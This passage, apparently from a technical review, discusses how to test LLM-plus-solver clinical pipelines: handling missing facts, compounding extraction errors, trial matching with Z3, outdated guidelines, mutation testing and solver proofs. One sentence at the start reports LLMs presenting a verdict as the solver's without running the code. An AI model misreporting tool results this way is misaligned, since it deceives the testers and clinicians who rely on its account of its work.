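Visible failures can also be frequent. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, LLMs wrote code for Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of constraints can all be true at once. Even the best LLM's code had errors in about 25.5% of cases. Some LLMs also presented a verdict as the solver's without running the code, and it differed from the solver's actual verdict. Testers should therefore take the verdict from the solver's log. When a sound solver runs and returns a wrong answer, the likely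 cause is an error in translating the problem into formal language. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) traced essentially all such answers on non-clinical combinatorial problems to this translation step.

Simple checks can reveal some silent failures. For example, a range check would reject a body weight of 1,500 kg. It would not reject a mistaken entry of 150 kg, but a comparison with the patient's previous weight might.

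### What a rule does with a missing fact

Suppose the LLM overlooks warfarin in a note. Many rule systems treat every fact that is not on the list as false, so the bleeding rule does not fire and the patient gets no alert. The same convention can also trigger an action, if a rule contains a negation:

$$\text{SuggestNSAID} \leftarrow \text{kneePain} \wedge \neg\,\text{takesAnticoagulant}.$$

Here the missing fact leads the pipeline to suggest ibuprofen to a patient on warfarin.

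If the system instead treats a missing fact as "unknown", neither rule reaches a conclusion, and the pipeline can ask the doctor or abstain. But notes rarely list all the drugs a patient does *not* take, so a pipeline that treated every unmentioned drug as unknown would abstain on almost every patient. Designers therefore usually need different policies for different facts.

*SatIR* (2026), a system that searches for suitable clinical trials, assumes that a patient's record will mention anything salient. For each missing fact, an LLM judges whether its absence supports a trial's condition, refutes it or leaves it open. For example, a record that does not mention a ruptured appendix counts as evidence against one. The assumption is sensible, but it can fail under distribution shift. A two-line triage note may omit salient facts that a thorough discharge letter would include.

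Solvers such as Z3 can fill in missing facts with values that make a patient eligible. Let $F$ be the facts about a patient and $L$ the trial's criteria. A common design calls the patient eligible if $F \wedge L$ is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes everything true. If the trial requires a platelet count of at least 100 and the note gives none, the solver can assign 150, and the patient passes.

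The tester exposes the problem with a second query, which checks whether $F \wedge \neg L$ is satisfiable. It is satisfiable here because the count could equally be 80. If both queries succeed, eligibility depends on the missing facts, and if both fail, the extracted facts contradict each other.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a trial matcher that labels each fact as observed, imputed under a written policy, or unresolved. Its test used 363 patient–trial pairs from the 2021 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests for search systems. With GPT-5-mini as its LLM, VERDICT disagreed with the official judgement on 59 pairs. Of these disagreements, 31 arose because VERDICT filled in missing evidence differently from the benchmark, and only 10 because it misread the text. The 31 are not necessarily mistakes,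 because the benchmark has no stated policy on missing facts.

Putting the policy in an LLM's prompt is a weak alternative to enforcing it with a solver. Even after the testers applied the policy to each missing fact, the LLM matchers reached the required decision in only 71% to 81% of cases.

### How small errors add up

If a decision needs $k$ facts and the LLM extracts each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it extracts all of them correctly with probability $p^k$.

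| Facts needed | All right at 98% per fact | All right at 94% per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 90% | 73% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% |
| 20 | 67% | 29% |

When a decision needs five facts, a change in the notes that lowers per-fact accuracy by four percentage points lowers per-case accuracy by about 17. A hospital that monitors only per-fact accuracy could easily underestimate the damage.

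Extraction errors are often not independent. One illegible or badly formatted note can spoil every fact in it, while the next note causes no trouble. Without the assumption of independence, the share of fully correct cases can lie anywhere in the range

$$1-k(1-p) \;\le\; P(\text{all right}) \;\le\; p,$$

where $p$ is the accuracy for each fact and the lower limit is zero if the formula gives a negative number. For five facts at 94%, this is 70% to 94%. The independent estimate of 73% is close to the pessimistic end, so clustering will usually make the true share higher. To find it, testers have to count fully correct cases directly.

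VERDICT's audit found that the translation preserved the meaning of 99.6% of individual conditions, but only 94.3% of criteria were entirely correct. If misread conditions were the only source of error and occurred independently, a criterion would need about 15 conditions to produce that gap, so some of the errors may lie in how the conditions were combined. Errors were much more common in MedDEx's cancer stages, which combine the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread (M). With Qwen2.5-7B, all three were correct in only 26.9% of English cases. If the three were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each would be correct about 65% of the time.

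A wrong fact does no harm if the correct one would have led to the same decision. If the LLM writes "warfarin" for a patient on apixaban, the bleeding alert is still correct, because both drugs are anticoagulants. When Lu and colleagues removed the rules that calculate the stage, exact staging accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points, but agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points. Different stages can lead to the same treatment, which probably explains much of the difference. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) similarly reports an F1 of 0.861 for finding conflicts between guidelines, despite a 20% error rate in extraction.

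Harm also depends on the patient. Suppose a trial has five conditions and the LLM reads each correctly 98% of the time, independently. A patient who meets all five is accepted only if every reading is right, which happens 90% of the time. A patient who fails exactly one is accepted only if the LLM misreads that condition and reads the other four correctly:

$$0.02 \times 0.98^4 \approx 1.8\%.$$

Misread facts therefore reduce sensitivity much more than specificity. Missing facts have the opposite effect in a system that checks satisfiability, because they can let an ineligible patient through but never exclude an eligible one.

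### Matching patients to trials with Z3

Both effects may be at work in Qu, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction and Logical Verification*. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. The LLM infers facts that the patient's description implies but does not state.
2. It writes the stated facts, the inferred facts and the trial's criteria as constraints.
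3. Z3 checks whether all the constraints can be true together. If so, the patient is eligible.
4. If Z3 reports an error in the code, the LLM gets the error message and tries again.

The first step, abduction, supplies a plausible explanation or unstated fact. In the study's example, a trial requires an ECOG score of at least 3. ECOG scores describe how well patients cope with daily life, and patients with a score of 3 spend more than half their waking hours in a bed or chair. The patient's note gives no score but records that he walks independently and can shop for groceries. Without abduction, Z3 can assign him any score and may declare him eligible. When the LLM adds that his score is 0 or 1, Z3 finds the contradiction. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) describes an earlier Z3 matcher in which the LLM could also infer likely values, with a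 comment in the code to justify them.

Qu and colleagues tested 100 eligible and 100 ineligible pairs from each of three TREC years. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three LLMs, with sensitivity and specificity in brackets.

| Method | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, direct answer | 64.5 (86.7 / 42.3) | 65.0 (88.7 / 41.3) | 58.0 (91.3 / 24.7) |
| LLM, step-by-step reasoning | 66.3 (79.7 / 52.8) | 68.8 (81.9 / 55.5) | 60.2 (82.3 / 38.0) |
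| Z3 without abduction | 70.3 (60.0 / 80.7) | 72.7 (59.0 / 86.3) | 74.3 (79.3 / 69.3) |
| Z3 with abduction | 69.1 (56.3 / 81.9) | 73.7 (57.3 / 90.0) | 75.7 (75.7 / 75.7) |

The LLMs alone accepted too many patients, while the Z3 pipelines rejected many more eligible patients. In 2023, TREC replaced prose descriptions with semi-structured questionnaires, which left more information fragmented or missing. Z3 without abduction then became more permissive, as one would expect if more variables had no fixed value. But the patients and trials also changed, so the format may not fully explain the shift.

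Abduction raised average accuracy over the three years only slightly, from 72.4% to 72.8%. It mainly made the pipeline stricter, lowering sensitivity and raising specificity in every year. This is because an added fact can rule out ways of satisfying the criteria but cannot create new ones. If everything else stays fixed, abduction can therefore change "eligible" to "ineligible" but never the reverse.

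Whether a stricter pipeline is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Qu and colleagues imagine screening 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are eligible. At the 2023 rates, asking the LLM directly would flag about 762 patients, including 716 false positives. Z3 with abduction would flag about 268, including 230 false positives, which would save staff much work. They write that it would miss "slightly more" eligible patients, but the number missed would rise from about 4 to 12 at the 2023 rates, and from about 6 to 21 at the 2022 rates. Being missed is a serious loss for a patient with few other treatment options.

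Abduction had a clearer benefit in a stress test of missing evidence. Qu and colleagues took 100 cases that both Z3 pipelines had classified correctly and had GPT-3.5 Turbo remove or weaken evidence that was not supposed to be decisive. Accuracy was 98.0% with abduction and 91.5% without it. Wrong acceptances fell from 15 to 2, while wrong rejections stayed at 2. However, people reviewed only the edits that changed an automatic classifier's prediction. If an edit removed decisive evidence without changing the prediction, the old label would have stayed in the answer key unnoticed.

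In one of the study's examples of silent failure, abduction left a patient's fitness for surgery unconstrained, and Z3 accepted an ineligible patient. In an example of visible failure, the code still failed after the last permitted repair, and the pipeline returned the label 0, which the study defines as "ineligible". Abstaining would have been safer, because returning a label makes a visible failure look like a decision.

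### Logic problems with swapped nouns

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) provides non-clinical evidence on whether a solver makes a pipeline more robust. The paper uses 81 reasoning problems in which other researchers had swapped important nouns for implausible ones without changing the logic or the correct answer. In LINC, the neuro-symbolic method tested, an LLM translates the text into first-order logic, and a theorem prover, Prover9, decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the swap.

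| LLM | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | LINC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 85 → 44 | 88 → 62 | 60 → 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84 → 65 | 88 → 86 | 67 → 67 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93 → 81 | 89 → 90 | 70 → 74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 73 | 93 → 90 | 69 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 → 48 | 93 → 73 | 60 → 56 |

With every LLM, LINC's accuracy changed by less than five points but stayed below that of step-by-step reasoning, even after the swap. Step-by-step reasoning is therefore the better choice here for a user who cares about correct answers, although it is less stable.

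The result also depends on the type of edit. Swapping nouns changes the names in a formula but not its structure, so it makes the translation step only slightly harder. *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), also non-clinical, added irrelevant sentences to logic problems. This hurt methods that translate text into logic more than it hurt LLMs reasoning in plain language. Inserting one "not" reduced the accuracy of both by 12% to 13% on average.

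Bansal and colleagues examined translation errors on a larger set of 204 problems. The LLM translated each problem ten times, and Prover9 could not process 341 of the 2,040 translations. Typical causes were missing brackets and predicates with inconsistent numbers of arguments, such as Likes(x, y) in one line and Likes(x) in another.

Other translations failed silently. When the LLM used both "Dog" and "CuteDog", it did not include a formula linking the two, so Prover9 returned "uncertain" for problems with a definite answer. The clinical equivalent would be an LLM that extracts "ibuprofen 400 mg tablet" when the rule table lists only "ibuprofen".

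Bansal and colleagues also sent Prover9's error messages back to the LLM, with up to three retries. More formulas ran, but accuracy fell because more of them had the wrong meaning. LINC takes a majority vote and leaves out translations that do not run, so a bad repair may be worse than none, since it adds a wrong vote. These tests were preliminary, but they are a good reason not to count every repair that makes a formula run as an improvement.

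### Valid output that contradicts itself

Harada (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models*, measured both visible failures and a kind of error that a format check misses. Three LLMs received six synthetic emergency cases, each revealed in three stages. At each stage, the LLM had to return JSON, a structured data format, with probabilities for ten diagnoses and eight actions. It also had to name its top action separately. Harada used 21 versions of the prompt that differed in features such as politeness, urgency and length.

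An output was invalid if the program could not use it, for example because a probability was missing. Among valid outputs, Harada checked whether the action named as the top choice also had the highest probability. These results are for the last stage under the baseline condition, and the final column is calculated from the other two.

| LLM | Invalid | Top action matches, among valid outputs | Valid and matching, among all outputs |
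|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 38.9% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 19.8% | 95.7% | 77% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 26.7% | 98.9% | 72% |

Gemma would rank first in a test that counted only invalid outputs, but its named action conflicted with its own probabilities more often than any other model's did. When they conflict, a rule that uses the named action could produce a different result from one that uses the probabilities. Ties may explain some of Gemma's mismatches, since the LLMs often rounded their probabilities and two actions can share the highest value. Harada did not assess whether any of the recommended actions were medically correct.

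Instructions meant to stabilise the output did not reliably help. With them, gpt-oss's rate of invalid outputs at the last stage rose from 26.7% to 39.9%. Across all models and conditions, the top action at that stage differed from the one under the neutral prompt in 25% to 58% of valid comparisons. Some of these differences may be random, because the temperature was above zero and none of the reported comparisons is between two neutral runs.

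### Testing the translation step alone

A paired stress test can cover the translation step alone by scoring the extracted facts. The tester needs notes whose facts are known, either because clinicians have annotated them or because the tester wrote the notes from a list of facts. Each edited version also needs its own list of correct facts. If the pipeline retries failed translations, the tester saves the output before and after the retries. The tester then classifies each output as a visible failure, a silent failure (valid, but with at least one wrong or missing fact) or fully correct. The tester can also sort the silent failures by cause, such as an invented drug, a lost negation or a wrong unit.

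If the LLM translates rules or trial criteria instead of patient facts, the tester has to compare formulas, and two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this in a non-clinical benchmark by comparing which combinations of values each formula allows. A wrong formula can be too permissive, too strict or both. For a trial open to ages 18 to 65, a translation that omits the upper limit is too permissive, while one that raises the minimum age to 21 is too strict.

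Here are invented results for 100 notes:

| | Visible failures | Silent failures | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 2 | 6 | 92 |
| Edited notes, first output | 12 | 9 | 79 |
| Edited notes, after retries | 1 | 17 | 82 |

*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) follows a common convention of reporting the share of translations that run and the accuracy among those that do. In this example, retries raise the first figure from 88% to 99% and lower the second from 90% to 83%. Out of all 100 notes, the retries fixed three but turned eight visible failures into silent ones. Some of those eight may not change an alert, which the tester can check by also running the rules on the known facts. But if the pipeline would otherwise have sent the failed notes to a pharmacist, eight notes that would have been reviewed now produce wrong facts instead.

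## Incomplete and outdated rules, ontologies and guidelines

Even if the translation step extracts every fact correctly, a pipeline can give a wrong answer because its rules are out of date. The table shows four ways this could happen to the invented bleeding-alert pipeline, assuming the LLM makes no errors in reading the note.

| What the rules lack | Extracted facts | Pipeline's output | Correct output |
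|---|---|---|---|
| A newly approved anticoagulant | New drug, ibuprofen | No alert | Alert |
| A revised guideline that exempts NSAID gels | Warfarin, ibuprofen gel | Alert | No alert |
| A local threshold: this ward warns at an INR above 3.5, not 4 | INR of 3.8 | No warning | Warning |
| Any rule for this kind of patient | Haemophilia (an inherited clotting disorder), ibuprofen | No alert | Alert |

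The doctor cannot tell from these outputs that they are doubtful. "No alert" looks the same whether the rules checked the patient and found no danger or had nothing to check. The designers could partly fix this by adding a third list, of drugs known to be irrelevant to the rule, and having a pharmacist review any drug that is on none of the three lists. This would catch the new anticoagulant but not the problems with the gel, the threshold or the haemophilia.

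### Old rules with a new answer key

Guideline updates sometimes remove recommendations. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models (2026)* gives an example from bladder and urinary tract cancer. In 2024, the European guideline said doctors could consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients whose cancer had progressed after other treatments. The 2025 edition removed its recommendations for the drug after its US approval for this cancer was withdrawn. A rule table based on the 2024 edition would still list the drug as an option.

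To measure the damage from a revision, a tester can proceed as follows:

1. List the recommendations that differ between the two editions.
2. Collect cases that the differences affect, plus control cases that they do not.
3. Have clinicians write the correct answer to each case under both editions.
4. Run the old and the new rules on all the cases and score them against the relevant answer keys.

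Suppose there are 100 cases, and the revision reverses the correct answer (alert or no alert) in 20 of them.

| Rules | Answer key | Correct, affected cases (of 20) | Correct, controls (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Old | New | 1 | 76 | 77 |
| New | New | 18 | 76 | 94 |

The old rules score 18 points lower even though the pipeline has not changed. They still get only one of the affected cases right, and only because an extraction error happens to produce the new answer. The controls show whether the update broke anything else.

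Researchers have also scored LLMs against two answer keys. *Facts Fade Fast (2025)* took 512 medical questions whose answers had changed and scored each model against both the outdated and the latest answers. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the latest answers, the largest such difference among the models, and OLMo scored 2.9 points higher.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* used multiple-choice questions that each offered the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two other wrong options together only 2.9%. Most of its errors were therefore outdated recommendations, which are harder for a doctor to spot than nonsense because they used to be correct.

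Searching the literature did not reliably solve this. In a separate run, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines rose from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of search tools but fell to 76.6% with another. In one failure, the model found the right guideline, then retrieved other documents from the web and answered incorrectly. The study attributes this to conflicts between the documents, which is plausible, but one example cannot show how common the problem is.

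### When the LLM has the new text

In rule-guided generation and knowledge retrieval, the LLM reads the guideline and writes the answer itself, so replacing the old text with the new may not be enough to update its answers. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* with ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 real revisions to guideline recommendations. They gave 14 LLMs the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included the whole revision.

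| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because an answer can omit part of a revision and still be correct. Models did worse on longer recommendations, which contain more to omit. However, two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were also clinically incorrect.

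Telling Qwen3-4B to prioritize the updated evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had no clear effect on completeness. Outdated content persisted most when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation or the patients it applied to, perhaps because most of the old wording remained valid.

GPT-5 also extracted and verified the revisions, so its mistakes could have affected both the questions and the grades. The clinicians found a larger gap between recognition and completeness than GPT-5 did on the same answers, which is reassuring about the grades, but they did not check the full set of revisions.

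A rule table avoids this problem, because once someone has entered the new threshold correctly, the program applies it every time. But if an LLM drafts the new rule from the guideline, the same omissions could enter the table and affect every later patient.

### Deleting part of the knowledge

Testers can simulate missing knowledge by deleting a known share of the rules or graph connections and running the same cases again. The effect depends on which entries are deleted as well as how many. The four drugs in the invented pipeline's table are warfarin, apixaban, ibuprofen and naproxen. If 70% of the patients who need an alert take apixaban and the rest take warfarin, deleting apixaban loses 70% of the alerts and deleting warfarin loses 30%, though each is a quarter of the table. A tester should therefore repeat random deletions several times and also deliberately delete the most important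 entries.

Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, did both. They built a graph of 847,392 biomedical concepts and trained a neural network on it to score whether an LLM's advice was physiologically safe. They then used these scores as the training signal for a 7-billion-parameter LLM. The results below are for synthetic cases.

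| Connections deleted from the graph | Answers rated safe |
|---|---|
| None | 90.8% |
| 10%, at random | 88.6% |
| 20%, at random | 85.9% |
| 30%, at random | 81.4% |
| 10%, the most severe interactions | 86.1% |

Deleting the most severe interactions did about twice as much damage as deleting the same number at random. However, the ratings come from the graph-based scorer. If that scorer had lost the same connections, it would have missed some of the new dangers, and the true damage would be larger than measured. The paper also reports that the rate of physiologically impossible statements rose from 5.1% to 9.5% when 30% of connections were deleted. It describes this measure as a physician rating of six methods, none of which is a version with deletions, so the source of the 9.5% figure is unclear.

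The results also do not transfer directly to a pipeline that queries its graph for every patient. The LLM in this study uses the graph only during training, and it may have learned about a deleted interaction from other training text. A rule table has no other source for an interaction that is missing from it.

### Knowledge coverage debt

Abdullah and colleagues use the term *knowledge coverage debt* for the problem that a graph is a snapshot of medical knowledge, which keeps changing. The debt grows fastest in fields such as oncology and immunotherapy, where knowledge changes faster than curators can usually update a graph. They mainly argue that missing knowledge makes the system too permissive. A scorer can't penalise an interaction that isn't in the graph, so a dangerous new combination may get a good score. Of the 332 errors they categorised in the training and validation cases, the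 largest group, 84, came mainly from gaps or mismatches in the graph.

They propose monitoring drug-safety feeds and updating the graph when, for example, more than 50 new severe interactions are missing. This is sensible but untested, and a simple count ignores how many patients each gap affects. A hospital could instead estimate

$$D = \sum_{r\in M} f_r h_r,$$

where $M$ is the set of missing facts, $f_r$ is how often fact $r$ matters to the hospital's patients, and $h_r$ is the harm from missing it. One missing interaction between two common drugs could then justify an update by itself. The estimate still depends on somebody finding the missing facts.

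Adding entries to a knowledge graph won't fix every gap. "Renal failure" can mean a sudden or a long-standing problem, and the two have different consequences for prescribing. If the graph maps both to one node, the pipeline will treat patients with either problem alike.

### Adding conflicting and irrelevant rules

A rule base can also contain too much. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* looks for contradictions that arise when a patient has several diseases and each has its own guideline. It covers 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a family of diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. An LLM, DeepSeek-V3.1, translates each recommendation into a condition $C$ and an action $A$. The solver Z3 then compares the rules in pairs. Broadly, two rules conflict if

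$$C_1 \wedge C_2 \text{ is satisfiable and } A_1 \text{ opposes } A_2,$$

meaning that some possible patient meets both conditions and gets opposite advice. For example, one rule recommends the drug for diabetes with reduced kidney function, and another forbids it for patients with symptomatic low blood pressure. A patient with all of these problems falls under both.

The test set had 226 pairs of rules, of which 97 were conflicts.

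| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic pipeline | 0.826 | 0.898 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 | 0.750 | 0.186 | 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.500 | 0.144 | 0.224 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.750 | 0.093 | 0.165 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.727 | 0.082 | 0.148 |

The LLMs' main problem was low recall. GPT-5 found about 18 of the 97 conflicts, while the pipeline found about 87.

The pipeline found 90% of the conflicts although about 20% of its 565 translated rules contained an error. If errors were independent and an error in either rule hid a conflict, it would have found only about $0.8^2 = 64\%$, so many errors probably did no harm in this task. More than half of the errors were lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" became a rule for everyone because the LLM left out the requirement that the patient have diabetes. A rule that is too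 broad still overlaps with the rules it contradicts, so the pipeline can still detect the conflict. Lost context would matter more in a system that recommends treatment, because the system would recommend a diabetes drug to people without diabetes.

The pipeline's high recall is probably an overestimate, because the test set came from the pipeline's own output, which clinical experts then corrected. Conflicts that the pipeline never proposed were less likely to enter the set.

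The test set's mix of conflicts also differed from that of the full rule base. There, after experts had corrected the translations, Z3 found 2,442 conflicts between partly overlapping conditions, as in the blood-pressure example, and 152 of other kinds. The test set included only 20 of the 2,442. The pipeline did especially well on direct contradictions, so its F1 could be lower on the full rule base's mix. Many doctors would also read the blood-pressure rule as an ordinary exception rather than a conflict.

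#### Zero to eight extra rules

The study then added between zero and eight irrelevant rules to each pair and shuffled them, to imitate a search that returns too much. The extra rules had no known logical relation to any other rule, so the correct answer for each pair stayed the same. The F1 scores of all the LLMs fell sharply as the number of irrelevant rules grew.

This tests whether an LLM can find two relevant rules in a longer prompt. It barely tests the solver, because Z3 compares two rules at a time and an unrelated third rule cannot change the result. It also doesn't cover missing rules, errors in reading patients' notes or, most importantly, extra rules that are relevant but outdated.

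The same guidelines would suit that harder test. Older ones often rule out SGLT2 inhibitors at an eGFR (a measure of kidney function) below 30, while newer ones lower the limit to 20 or 25 or drop it for some uses. A tester could add an old rule to a current rule base and enter a patient with an eGFR of 27, for whom the old rule forbids the drug and the new one may recommend it. Z3 can detect the contradiction, but it can't determine which rule is current unless each rule has a date and the system has a policy for using the dates. The tester would check whether the pipeline follows the new rule, follows the old one or refers the conflict to a doctor.

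### One deliberate error at a time

Hospitals usually keep a suite of test patients to run whenever someone edits the rules. Mutation testing measures how well that suite detects errors in the rules. A program makes mutants, each a copy of the rules with one deliberate error, and runs the suite on each. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

Suppose the suite for the invented pipeline has two patients. One takes warfarin and ibuprofen and has an INR of 5, so the pipeline should give both the bleeding alert and the INR warning. The other takes no drugs, has an INR of 1 and should get neither. This suite misses all three of the following mutants:

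| Deliberate error | Test patient who would expose it |
|---|---|
| "Anticoagulant and NSAID" becomes "anticoagulant or NSAID" | Takes warfarin but no NSAID |
| Naproxen disappears from the NSAID list | Takes warfarin and naproxen |
| "INR above 4" becomes "INR of 4 or above" | Has an INR of exactly 4 |

Adding these three patients raises the score from 0 to 100%.

In *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice*, Laaber, Ali and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the rule engine of the Cancer Registry of Norway, which checks and combines reports about cancer patients. They made 2,279 mutants of 113 rules by introducing eight kinds of error, such as swapping "and" with "or" or reversing a comparison. The best automatically generated test suites scored between 0.96 and 1.

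The high scores are good evidence that the suites detect gross errors in logic, but weaker evidence that they detect outdated rules. None of the eight kinds of error deletes a code from a list or slightly moves a numerical threshold, which are typical changes between guideline versions. Changing "above 4" to "4 or below", as these mutants do, affects every patient, whereas changing it to "above 3.5" affects only patients with values between 3.5 and 4. Testers who care about guideline changes should make mutants from past revisions.

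A perfect mutation score also does not show that the original rule is right. If a tool gets its expected answers by running an outdated rule, it will record the outdated answers as correct, and the test will fail when somebody fixes the rule. Formal proof can check a stated property for all possible inputs, but people must still state the right property.

### Measuring coverage on real notes

Deletions and mutants start from what the rule base already contains, so they can't reveal what it never had. For that, testers need real notes:

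1. Take consecutive notes from the place of use.
2. Ask clinicians to list the facts and decisions that matter in each note, without showing them the ontology.
3. Check whether the rules or ontology can represent each item.
4. Sort the gaps into missing names, missing concepts and missing rules.

Clinicians should list the items before they see the ontology, because otherwise they may list only what fits it. In the MedFollow check on 20 notes, only about 40% of items fitted the ontology. Sorting the gaps by type shows what each repair would take. For example, a missing brand name can be fixed by adding one line, while a missing rule for patients with haemophilia needs a clinical decision.

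Small samples easily miss new items. If a new drug appears in 1% of notes, a sample of 100 has a $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ chance of missing it. With 300 notes, the chance falls to 5%. The hospital also has to repeat the check, because coverage declines as practice changes.

### Easy to edit, hard to notice

Supporters of symbolic systems often argue that rules are easier to update than models. *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around this advantage. Clinicians can add an exception or change a weight, and the system saves a dated copy of the rules and shows what changed. In the paper's example, a cardiologist finds a patient's chest pain atypical and lowers its weight with one click, which reduces the score for angina from 0.72 to 0.55.

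The argument is right about the edit itself. Abdullah and colleagues, whose LLM absorbs its graph during training, need about 43 hours of computing on graphics processors to rebuild the graph and retrain the models after an update. But a fast edit doesn't help until someone knows it is due. If a revision affects $r$ patients a week, the number of wrong outputs is about

$$W = r\,(t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{edit}}),$$

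where $t_{\text{notice}}$ is the time until someone notices the revision and $t_{\text{edit}}$ is the time needed to change and check the rule. With four affected patients a week, 26 weeks to notice and one week to edit, there are 108 wrong outputs. Cutting the edit to a day prevents only about three of them.

In Fan and colleagues' system, clinicians look for errors when its diagnosis differs from the reference diagnosis. After a guideline is revised, this works if the reference diagnoses follow the new version. If they come from old records, they will match the outdated rules, and clinicians will see no reason to edit those rules. The study's research questions cover accuracy, consistency and cost, but not how quickly or correctly clinicians update the rules after a revision.

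Rules also need continuing maintenance. The Norwegian registry's rules changed on 28 dates, and their number grew from 62 in December 2017 to 113 in January 2022, while the engine's code hardly changed. Medical experts define the rules, and the registry has an interface for editing them. A hospital that buys a rule-based system without assigning someone to maintain the rules will get little benefit from their being easy to edit.

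LLMs might reduce the time it takes to notice that a rule is outdated. In ChronoEvo, the best model's answers reflected 98% of revisions when given the relevant text, so an LLM could compare new guideline editions with the rules and flag differences for a pharmacist to review. But ChronoEvo did not require the models to find the new guideline, and because every case contained a real change, it can't show how often a model would raise a false alarm. Testers could measure this by including pairs of editions in which only the wording differs.

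## Proving properties of the rules instead of sampling cases

Testing a neuro-symbolic pipeline on a set of notes checks only those notes. Its rule table can be checked more completely because it takes a short list of facts, each with a limited number of values. Suppose the table in the invented pipeline takes four yes-or-no facts (warfarin, apixaban, ibuprofen and naproxen) and the planned length of the NSAID course, from 1 to 30 days. The table then has $2^4 \times 30 = 480$ possible inputs, and a program can try them all instantly.

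Nobody can do this with an LLM. There are too many possible inputs to check each one, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens. Analysing the network instead is also impractical. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) notes that deciding whether even a simple kind of neural network has a given property is NP-complete, which means that any known method can take impractically long on large networks.

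### Searching for a patient who breaks the property

Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible inputs, so trying them all soon becomes impractical for rules too. Z3, a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, avoids listing them and works with formulas that can combine logic with arithmetic.

Suppose the hospital wants fewer alerts and exempts patients on apixaban whose NSAID course lasts three days or less. Write $w$, $a$, $i$ and $n$ for the four drugs and $d$ for the days. A programmer changes the rule to

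$$\text{Alert} \leftrightarrow (w \vee a) \wedge (i \vee n) \wedge \neg(a \wedge d \le 3).$$

The hospital still wants an alert for every patient who takes warfarin and an NSAID, however short the course. This is the safety property, $w \wedge (i \vee n) \rightarrow \text{Alert}$. The check has four steps:

1. Declare the facts and their permitted values.
2. Enter the rule as a formula.
3. Add the opposite of the safety property: $w \wedge (i \vee n) \wedge \neg\text{Alert}$.
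4. Ask the solver for values that make everything true.

The solver finds counterexamples, such as a patient on warfarin, apixaban and ibuprofen for two days. This patient could be switching anticoagulants and still have both on their drug list. The exemption for apixaban cancels the alert that warfarin should trigger. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by entering the patient into the rule table.

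The programmer then limits the exemption to patients who do not take warfarin, $a \wedge \neg w \wedge d \le 3$, and repeats the check. Step 3 requires a patient on warfarin and an NSAID who gets no alert. Only the exemption could stop the alert, and it now applies only to patients not on warfarin. No values satisfy both conditions, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which proves the property for all 480 inputs.

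The solver can also return "unknown", for instance when it runs out of time. The tester has to treat this as an abstention, because the solver has found neither a proof nor a counterexample. In the study above, the checking program briefly reported a timeout as "holds", until a comparison with the known answers exposed the bug.

Only 9 of the 480 inputs reveal the faulty exemption. A tester who drew 100 inputs at random would miss it about 15% of the time, and 100 ordinary notes might well include no patient on both anticoagulants.

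A solver can also compare two inputs. Metamorphic testing could check that adding a drug never cancels an alert, but only on sampled pairs of notes. For the rule table, the solver can search all pairs at once, using two copies of the facts. It would also find the faulty exemption, since adding apixaban to warfarin and ibuprofen removes the alert. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) describes using the same method to look for a case where stronger security controls raise the risk rating.

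### CIV-Bench

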